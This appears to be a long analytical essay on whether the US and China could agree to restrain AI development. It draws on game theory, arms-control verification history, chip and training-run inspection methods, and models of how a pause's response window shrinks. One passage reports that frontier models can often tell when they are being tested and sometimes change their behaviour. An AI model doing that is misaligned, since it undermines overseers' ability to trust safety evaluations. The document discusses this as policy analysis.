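With a known threshold, each player's contribution can decide whether the group succeeds. Suppose six players will each lose €40 unless together they raise €120. If the other five have given €100, the sixth can save €40 by giving €20. Nobody gains by dropping out, so the group needs no outside enforcement. Barrett describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement. But a player who expects the others to give nothing does best by giving nothing too, which makes the game a stag hunt.

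Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from €60 to €180. Within that range, each extra euro lowers the chance of missing the target by 1/120, which is worth 33 cents to the player who gives it and €2 to the group. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because every player now does best to give nothing, whatever the others do. Yet if all six gave €30, they would be certain to reach the target, and each would lose €30 instead of €40.

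Uncertainty has this effect only if the range is wide enough. If the players knew the target was between €110 and €130, each euro within that range would be worth €2 to its giver, and cooperation would be stable again. The dividing line in this example is a range €40 wide, the same as each player's possible loss. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and behaviour changed sharply around it in their laboratory test.

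Barrett told Climate Central that countries would have an incentive to do too little unless uncertainty about the climate threshold fell almost to zero. That may be too pessimistic for AI. If each player in the example stood to lose €200 instead of €40, each euro a player gave would be worth €1.67 to that player, even with the wide range, and cooperation would be stable.

The same reasoning applies to rivals who don't know which advance in AI would be fatal. Suppose one of the next hundred steps will cause a catastrophe in which each side loses 100, and a one-step lead is worth 2. If both sides know which step it is, neither will take it. If they don't, the first step has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the side that takes it loses 1 on average and gains 2. Judged one at a time, each of the first fifty steps offers a gain at least as large as the expected loss, but together they carry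 a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both sides advance together, they take that risk without either gaining a lead. But if each side would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, even the first step has an expected loss of 10, which is more than the lead is worth.

### What can students tell us about states?

The players in such games are usually students with small sums at stake. They can't build institutions, and they don't answer to voters or generals. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepted that climate talks are much more complex but maintained that his game represents the basic interaction correctly.

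That defence is weaker for AI, because an AI leader might use its lead to dominate the others, which no player in Milinski's game could do. Real rivals also have to estimate the risk themselves, whereas the players were told it by someone they had little reason to doubt. Both differences suggest that states would find restraint harder. But two governments may coordinate more easily than six strangers, and they have years to talk.

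We therefore can't use the success rates to estimate how likely the United States and China are to agree. The experiments are better evidence against general claims. They show that people don't always free-ride when others might pay, and that people who know they face a shared disaster don't always avoid it. The finding about thresholds deserves more weight than any single success rate, because theory predicts it and several experiments support it.

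In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their mood and expectations did better, although committed free riders ignored these messages. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by using existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That advice works less well for two rivals, because neither can leave the other out.

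### How far do experts and leaders disagree?

A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about the future of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often about 5 per cent, and that between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40 per cent thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. The survey predates the AI incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

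Disagreement this large needn't prevent restraint. Suppose that racing brings the same gain in speed for evenly matched rivals in the moratorium model, but governments disagree about its risk. A government that puts the risk at 15 per cent will pause alongside its rival if *C*, which measures how bad it thinks extinction is relative to losing, is at least 1.6. The minimum rises to 6.8 at 5 per cent, about 38 at 1 per cent and nearly 390 at 0.1 per cent. Two governments that both thought extinction ten times as bad as losing could keep a pause even if one put the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 15, but not if one thought the risk was close to zero.

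One sceptical government can be enough to start a race. Suppose both governments set *C* at 5, but one puts the risk at 15 per cent and the other at 1 per cent. The sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried government would pause if its rival did, but *C* would have to be 8.86 for it to pause alone, so it races too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that both states see the same cost and leaves differing beliefs to future work.

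Leaders disagree in public about what matters most. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. These statements are a poor guide to private beliefs, because a chief executive can sign a warning and keep building AI, and a president can talk about winning while his officials worry about the danger.

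*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the US government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than it appears. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and ran some of the polls. In one, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. That shows a ban might be popular, but it is little evidence of what the US or Chinese government would give up for one.

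### Could evidence settle it?

Some of the disagreement is about values, which evidence may not change. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite judgement. Two leaders who agreed on every probability could still choose differently if one agreed with Compton and the other with the slogan.

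Other disagreements are factual, but the evidence may come late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nothing can decisively show how hard it is to control a superhuman AI until capable enough systems exist. Tests of today's systems help, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety. The paper also warns that apparent success in controlling early AGI could make governments complacent.

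Disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all looks like a soft constraint, because it can shrink as evidence accumulates and a new leader may bring different beliefs and values. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is closer to a structural barrier, because replacing both leaders would not reveal the threshold. But evidence that only narrowed the range of possible thresholds could be enough to make cooperation stable. In the six-player example, this happened once the range of possible targets was less than €40 wide.

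## Can rivals check each other without exposing their secrets?

Even if two governments agreed about the danger, each would want proof that the other was holding back. The obvious way to provide it is to let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom do this. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to limits. A state that worried about cheating could insist on inspections, so fear of cheating can't be the whole reason such agreements are rare.

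Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. A team that searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Under this *transparency–security trade-off*, inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that weaken the inspected side. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, and secure enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

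### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each period the two divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. A can reward B with a larger share for not arming. If B admits no inspectors, A has to rely on its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal of this kind is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*].

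The symbols mean:

- δ is the weight of the next period's payoffs, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the surplus, the total that the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most that A can offer B as a reward.
- *k* is what one period of arming costs B.
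- *W* is what B can expect once it has armed.
- *V* is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The left side is the reward that B expects to lose by cheating. B loses it if A finds out, either because B succeeds in arming, which A always notices, or because B fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is what B expects to gain by arming, minus the cost.

Suppose the two sides divide 10 units per period. With δ at 0.9, those units are worth 100 over the whole future. Without a deal, the two sides would fight, leaving A with 85 and B with 5. The fight would destroy the other 10, so *S* is 10. If λ is 0.1, τ is 0.2 and *k* is 1, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 10 = 2.52.

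If arming would raise B's prospects from 5 to 35, a gain of 30, the right side is −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.7. This is less than the reward, so the deal holds. If arming would raise B's prospects to 55, a gain of 50, the right side is 3.5 and the deal fails. A therefore needs a clearer view of B when the weapon is more decisive.

### What inspectors add and what they cost

If B stood to gain 50 from cheating, A would need to detect about 32 per cent of attempts instead of 20. If inspectors could raise detection to that level without learning anything else, the deal would hold. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspection doesn't expose other secrets, a deal is always possible, however much a side could gain by cheating, and detection never has to be perfect. In the example, perfect detection would deter B from cheating for any gain up to 111, which is more than the 100 at stake.

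Now suppose the inspectors' reports also help A's generals, so that A could expect 92 from a war instead of 85. A would then want at least 92 to keep the peace. B could expel the inspectors and start arming, which would give it a 10 per cent chance of 55 and a 90 per cent chance of 5. After the cost of arming, that is worth about 8.9, so B would want at least that much to let the inspectors stay. The two demands add up to 100.9, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both sides.

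Even a smaller leak makes the deal harder to keep. If the reports raised A's prospects in a war only to 88 and lowered B's to 4, the two could still agree. But A would demand more, leaving less to reward B, and A would then need to detect about 44 per cent of attempts. Inspection that thorough might leak more, which would raise the detection rate A needs again. If the leak grew fast enough as inspection increased, no level of inspection would work.

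How much inspections reveal depends on what inspectors have to visit and what else is there. To check a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons, they would visit a few large plants. A ban on turning that material into bombs covers small workshops that could be on any military base, so inspectors would have to see far more to be equally sure. The risk also varies by state, because a country with a free press and privately owned factories has already revealed much of what inspectors might discover.

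### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's three cases. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. US intelligence couldn't provide it, because Iraq had successfully hidden its programmes before. Some came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

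Iraq's weapons programmes needed thorough inspection, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who investigated the concealment learned about his security too. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to his security, including his palaces. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

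Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. The claim about inspection is plausible, since captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether inspectors' requests endangered the regime. The claim about war is less certain, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have invaded anyway, and Iraq did intend to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

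Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and the work was hard to hide. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspection because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance with the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930).

Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that intrusive supervision could check such limits, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it wanted to hide this from the French, whom it had promised to defend, as much as from its enemies. Inspectors would have revealed to the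 French that Britain could do little to keep its promise.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each side could count from a distance. As early as 1951, a CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did let inspectors in, after the two sides devised procedures that revealed less.

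The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. We can't tell from that figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, because governments in each case had other reasons to avoid limits. The best evidence that the trade-off mattered comes from the interwar period, when the same governments reached agreement on the weapons they could watch from outside and failed to do so on the others.

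### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles but failed to agree on one, and in the early 1970s they agreed to limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman later studied the same talks with Tristan Volpe and gave a different explanation in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They write that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but could not show whether a rocket was meant to carry a satellite or a warhead, because both programmes used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still left from open pads, so the two were easier to tell apart. Both explanations may be partly right, but the first suggests watching more closely, while the second suggests making what is forbidden look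 different from what is allowed.

Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It determines how much inspection a deal needs. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspection gives away. They apply the scales to 24 kinds of weapon, some of which changed category over time:

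| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits that states can check from outside, or with restricted visits: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection that states can tolerate: nuclear technology | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. States have still accepted inspectors, partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

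Arms control can fail when the inspections it requires would reveal too much. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed. Any spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. Inspections might have established what each spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration judged that they would disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites.

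Only five of the technologies ever fell in the dead zone. The one agreement on any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the mechanism makes sense and the records of the satellite talks support it.

AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall in the dead zone and that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable" challenges. The signs of a military purpose would be deep inside a system's code, and a government that disclosed the code might expose many other weapons and products that rely on similar code. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what AI they have, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

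The prediction is strongest for military AI. If a treaty limited every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would have to tell permitted computations from forbidden ones, but not an army's model from a bank's. That is also hard, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which, like nuclear material, are easier to find than software.

Coe and Vaynman mention a historical parallel to such a treaty in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked the ban without visiting any barracks, but every country would have lost its lorries and buses. A ban on giant AI data centres could similarly be checked without inspecting military sites, but countries would lose the civilian uses of those centres.

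Vaynman and Volpe have since suggested another approach, a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and lucrative markets. The plan could help with weapons but would do less about transformative AI, because a general-purpose system trained for ordinary customers could be as dangerous as one labelled military.

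### What can anyone check about AI?

States that limit AI need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to halt the development of superintelligence.) Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assess how well states could verify several kinds of agreement:

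| Example of an agreement | If states tried today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

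They conclude that states could already verify many AI agreements. But the rows marked "yes" today are mostly about sharing, and mutual restraint belongs in the fourth row, which is still marked "no". The "yes" in that row's last column is a forecast that depends on governments paying for the work. The forecast has some substance, since it accounts for training spread over many sites and rapid progress in algorithms, both of which make checking harder.

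The production and location of chips are the easiest things to check, because chips are physical objects. Governments could begin to track them, and the machines that make them, with registers and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists this tracking among the jobs that must start early. But the most powerful gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty would have to include them or accept a loophole.

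Outsiders can see large data centres and estimate their power supply, but they can't see what the chips inside are doing. An American official made the same point about nuclear plants in 1967, writing that a country could often locate them by its own means but could rarely find out what went on in them without inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accepts that power use, heat and network traffic give only some clues from outside. For reasonable assurance, it would probably add tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors in the building. Where even these are not enough, owners would have to switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

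That last rule matters because checking it needs hardly any new technology. An inspector can see that a machine has no power without learning anything about the models it used to run. So for known sites, the trade-off between verification and secrecy is mild for a complete shutdown and severe for a limit that lets developers continue some kinds of work.

To check a training run, an inspector could repeat parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and the inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns them on trusted chips and compares the results with the saved copies. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, rerunning 50 would expose the fraud about 92 per cent of the time. Power meters could then show whether the declared runs accounted for all the computing at the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)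 lists the method's unsolved problems, including how to guard against data designed to fool the rerun and how to estimate the power a given job should use.

Algorithmic research is much harder to check. A new training method may begin as an idea and end as a few pages of code, so satellites and power meters may detect nothing. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a large secret programme, but probably not a small one. Governments can limit experiments that need many chips, but those limits wouldn't cover theory or small tests.

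The use of existing models is also hard to check, because anyone with a copy of a model can run it. Harack and colleagues note that a person can modify and use a published model on ordinary hardware for a few thousand dollars. Inspectors could eventually check heavy use in data centres with the same methods they would use to check training. But they could not track every copy, and armed forces would be unlikely to let a rival examine the AI in their drones.

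### Checking a computation without seeing it

Chatham House's objection that China cannot accept outsiders' access to its model weights assumes that an inspector has to see the weights. Harack and colleagues describe a way to avoid this:

1. While a developer's chips work, approved hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them. It works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can swap.
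2. The developer later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and both guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment.
4. They run the treaty's checks, including secret tests that the other state has supplied.
5. Both sides receive the results and nothing else.

If this worked perfectly, each side could prove it had followed the rules while keeping every other secret. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspection would raise τ without changing what either side could expect from a war. Harack and colleagues say no real system will be perfect, but they think one can come close.

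One version of hardware-based checking relies on security features that some leading AI chips already have. But nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so Beijing would have reason to distrust Nvidia's chips, and Washington Huawei's. The other puts the checking hardware in the network that connects the chips. Such devices can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods, which both states could supervise together, but nobody yet knows what they would cost at scale.

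Experts disagree about how long it would take to develop these checks. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips within several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. The two estimates are partly about different things, because a device that works in a laboratory may still fail against an intelligence service trying to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

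They also describe three methods that depend on people and are closer to ready: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. With chip features, network devices and physical sensors, that makes six largely independent layers. If each caught 30 per cent of violations, all six would catch 88 per cent. At 20 per cent each, they would catch 74 per cent, just short of the 77 per cent that the earlier breakout example required. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The layers could also fail together. For example, a state that controlled its engineers' families might silence both whistleblowers and interviewees.

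Trial inspections would reduce some of this guesswork. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of chips, using methods designed to protect trade secrets. Allies could run the first trials, since they have less to fear from each other, but their success would be little evidence of how a rival would behave.

### What would perfect tools leave unsolved?

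Secure chips, reliable network devices and trusted data centres are engineering problems. They may take a long time to build, but no known law of logic or physics rules them out. Other problems would remain even if every device worked.

Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about, so even a perfect meter in every declared data centre would not detect an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which leave more traces than smaller ones. Better records of chip sales would make undeclared sites harder to hide, but a state can never prove directly that it has none and can only give its rival enough access to search for them.

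Another problem is that the fact being checked may itself be the secret. Encryption would not have helped Britain in the 1930s, because Britain wanted to hide how few weapons it had. A state that proves it has only a certain number of chips also shows its rival how far behind it is and where to aim in a war. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites. They also suggest research on data centres built in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places. These measures would reduce what a rival learned about targets, but they would not hide a weakness that the treaty required a state to declare.

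Some tools for checking compliance create a new danger because a rival could misuse them. The draft treaty would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not confirm that their owner was complying. A government might accept a meter on its chips but refuse an off switch that a rival could learn to use in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any tool that can be used both to check compliance and to punish violations, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

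Governments would also have to work out which rule to adopt, even if inspection were perfect. Inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below the limit on computing power and still not know whether the model was safe.

The most serious limit is that B may succeed in arming before A can react. In Coe and Vaynman's example again, with a gain of 50 and inspectors who detect every attempt and leak nothing, the left side of the condition is now 9. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, the right side is 3.5 and B keeps the deal. At 30 per cent, the right side is 12.5 and B cheats even though A is certain to find out. B cheats whenever the chance is above about 22 per cent. Coe and Vaynman's proof that harmless inspection always allows a deal assumes that each period is short enough for A to react before B has got very far.

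That assumption was fair for battleships. For AI, whether it holds depends on how close a permitted project is to a decisive advantage. If a developer could gain that advantage within days of breaking the rules, faster detection would help only if the other side could also respond within days, a limit similar to Fudenberg and Koh's maximum lag. An agreement could make a timely response more likely by stopping development early enough that a cheat would need months of large-scale computing to gain the advantage.

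## Does the chance of an agreement run out as computing power grows and AI spreads?

An agreement that at first gives each side a year to stop a cheater may later give them only a few months. Coordination would then become impossible after a certain date, even if nobody's intentions had changed. Research on why states go to war offers a general account of how this happens.

### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

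War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is nearly always a division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational states may still fail to settle on one. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone, even though each knows exactly what the other wants. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. Repeated play doesn't solve it, because a dead man can't retaliate. An AI breakout that gave one state a decisive advantage would create the same problem.

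Suppose each of two states has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war if it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance if its rival does, and that war would do each side damage worth 15 per cent of what they are fighting over, whether it wins or loses. Attacking first is then worth 55 per cent to each state, so each will insist on at least that much to refrain, and no division can give both of them 55 per cent. Fearon's general condition is that no peaceful bargain is self-enforcing when the advantage of striking first (40 points here) is greater than the two sides' combined damage from war (30).

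Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this case and two others share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift of power. In each period of his model, two states divide a pie worth 1. All the pies together are worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ), where δ is again the weight of the next period's payoffs. At any time *t*, either state can use force to lock in a payoff, *M*₁(*t*) for state 1 and *M*₂(*t*) for state 2.

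Suppose state 1 is weak now but getting stronger. To stop state 2 from attacking while it still can, state 1 must offer it at least *M*₂(*t*). It can hand over the whole of this period's pie. But it can't credibly promise to give up what it will soon be able to take by force, so its best offer is 1 + δ[*B* − *M*₁(*t* + 1)]. If that is less than *M*₂(*t*), state 2 attacks. Rearranging gives Powell's condition for bargaining to fail:

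δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the saving.

For example, let δ be 0.9, so that all the pies are worth 10, and let war destroy a fifth of that value. State 1 would win a war 30 per cent of the time now and 70 per cent of the time next period. Fighting now is worth 5.6 to state 2, but state 1's best credible offer is worth only 4.96, so state 2 attacks. If the same rise took three periods, state 1 could offer the whole pie in each of them. That offer would be worth up to 5.9 to state 2, which would do better to accept it. So whether state 2 attacks depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size.

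Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on how much war destroys. Powell shows that if both states care enough about the future, one sudden shift leads to war when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

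*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack. Powell's arithmetic suggests that open war between nuclear powers is less likely than that, because each could expect to lose far more than half of what was at stake. But a country that is ahead in AI can also lock in its advantage by racing, with much smaller losses than in a war. If a pause would let its rival become stronger, the leader may race for the same reason that state 2 attacks.

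Chips raise a related problem because they are a source of power as well as something to bargain over. A state that gives some up may face larger demands later. Powell reports Fearon's result that this need not cause a war if each concession shifts power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that shifts power a lot, such as giving up a mountain pass. An agreement to share or remove chips might therefore be easier to keep if it moved in small steps, none of which gave one side a decisive capability.

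### A pause with a clock

In Powell's examples one state visibly grows stronger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan describes a pause in which neither side's AI improves at all, yet the time available to stop a cheat still shrinks. It works like this:

1. A leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI. Their stock of chips keeps growing, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so their capacity for research doubles only once a year.
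2. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. It provides 81 per cent of the follower's speed at first, but fades as the gap closes.
3. Because diffusion fades, the follower needs 12 months to draw level with a leader only six months ahead.
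4. If the follower waits two years before cheating, it has four times the research capacity and the same gap to close. It then needs only 5.74 months.

If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closed a share *k* of the gap *G* each month, the follower would catch up in ln(1 + *kG*/*a*)/*k* months. More chips raise *a*, which shortens this time. A treaty that required inspectors to find any breakout within a year would therefore work at the start of this pause but fail later. A follower that restarted at month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who found the breakout ten months after the restart would be too late, even though they had met the treaty's deadline.

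Gan then asks when both countries would keep such an agreement. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each side, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. By the breakout condition, a side keeps the agreement if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. If inspectors would find a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of doing so within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. A shorter window therefore requires a higher detection rate.

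Monitoring at level *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation's payoff is only 1.5 higher than a race's, so neither country will accept an *m* above 0.0556. Monitoring within that limit is enough to sustain cooperation only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
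|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for the inspections. The window falls to its critical length at month 18.9. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date:

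| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The other side needs two months to respond to a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |
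| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The model stops at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause because by then a side that cheats no longer has time to catch up before both sides restart anyway. So if monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't fail within the model. Matched safety research also helps, because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, which leaves both sides less tempted to cheat and willing to pay for more monitoring.

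A pause is harder to keep between close rivals. A follower with computing power equal to the leader's would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, which is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, so an agreement could at least begin.

These dates follow from a scenario's assumptions and don't estimate how long a real treaty would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control, and takes several other inputs from forecasters' judgements. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it assumes only that computing power grows and the frontier stays frozen.

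The standard of deterrence is also lenient. Catching 32 per cent of breakouts is enough to deter two governments that calculate as the model assumes, but it leaves a breakout with a 68 per cent chance of success. A government that wanted that chance to be at most 10 per cent would need *m* to be 0.19 even at the start, more than three times what either country would accept, so the agreement in the example could never begin.

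Time can also work in favour of an agreement. The example assumes that a race between the two countries has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, but the chance is 80 per cent in the scenario it is based on. When Gan uses the higher figure, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart isn't credible, so nothing deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. Greater danger may therefore not always favour restraint, since it can also make a rival too frightened to punish cheating.

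Gan works out each date separately, so the example leaves out the danger that an agreement with a foreseeable end will unravel early. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, which shortens the time a breakout would take. The two sides could avoid early unraveling by freezing the follower's research capacity along with its AI, so that a breakout at month 24 would take as long as one on the first day.

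### The five-year pause in Plan A

*AI 2040* gives the most detailed public timetable for an agreement. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, raise a shared limit on AI capability in the early 2030s, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and restart in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

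A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but this doesn't show that Plan A would fail. Gan's pause begins when AI has just learned to automate machine-learning engineering, well below the level at which Plan A stops. Gan also assumes the cheating side can secretly run its whole usual research programme, which Plan A tries to prevent by moving nearly all chips into data centres that the other side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

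In Gan's model, research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the follower's chips would have about 12 per cent of its research capacity. Even if the project's hidden stock of chips doubled every six months, like everyone else's, it would need three years to reach the capacity Gan's follower starts with. With the rest of the example unchanged, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to about month 55. By then a five-year pause has only five months left, which is less time than the cheat would need. On these numbers the pause could just about last to its planned end, but a modest increase in the cost of monitoring would break it.

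Plan A's creators also think that their agreement has a deadline. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why the parties should get what they want from it within a decade or two:

- Treaties collapse for political reasons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Each side has to assume that the other is using its hidden chips for the most dangerous project it can. The project calculates that such an effort would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.
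- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once an ordinary university computer can train a dangerous AI, no inspectorate can be sure of finding everyone who has one.

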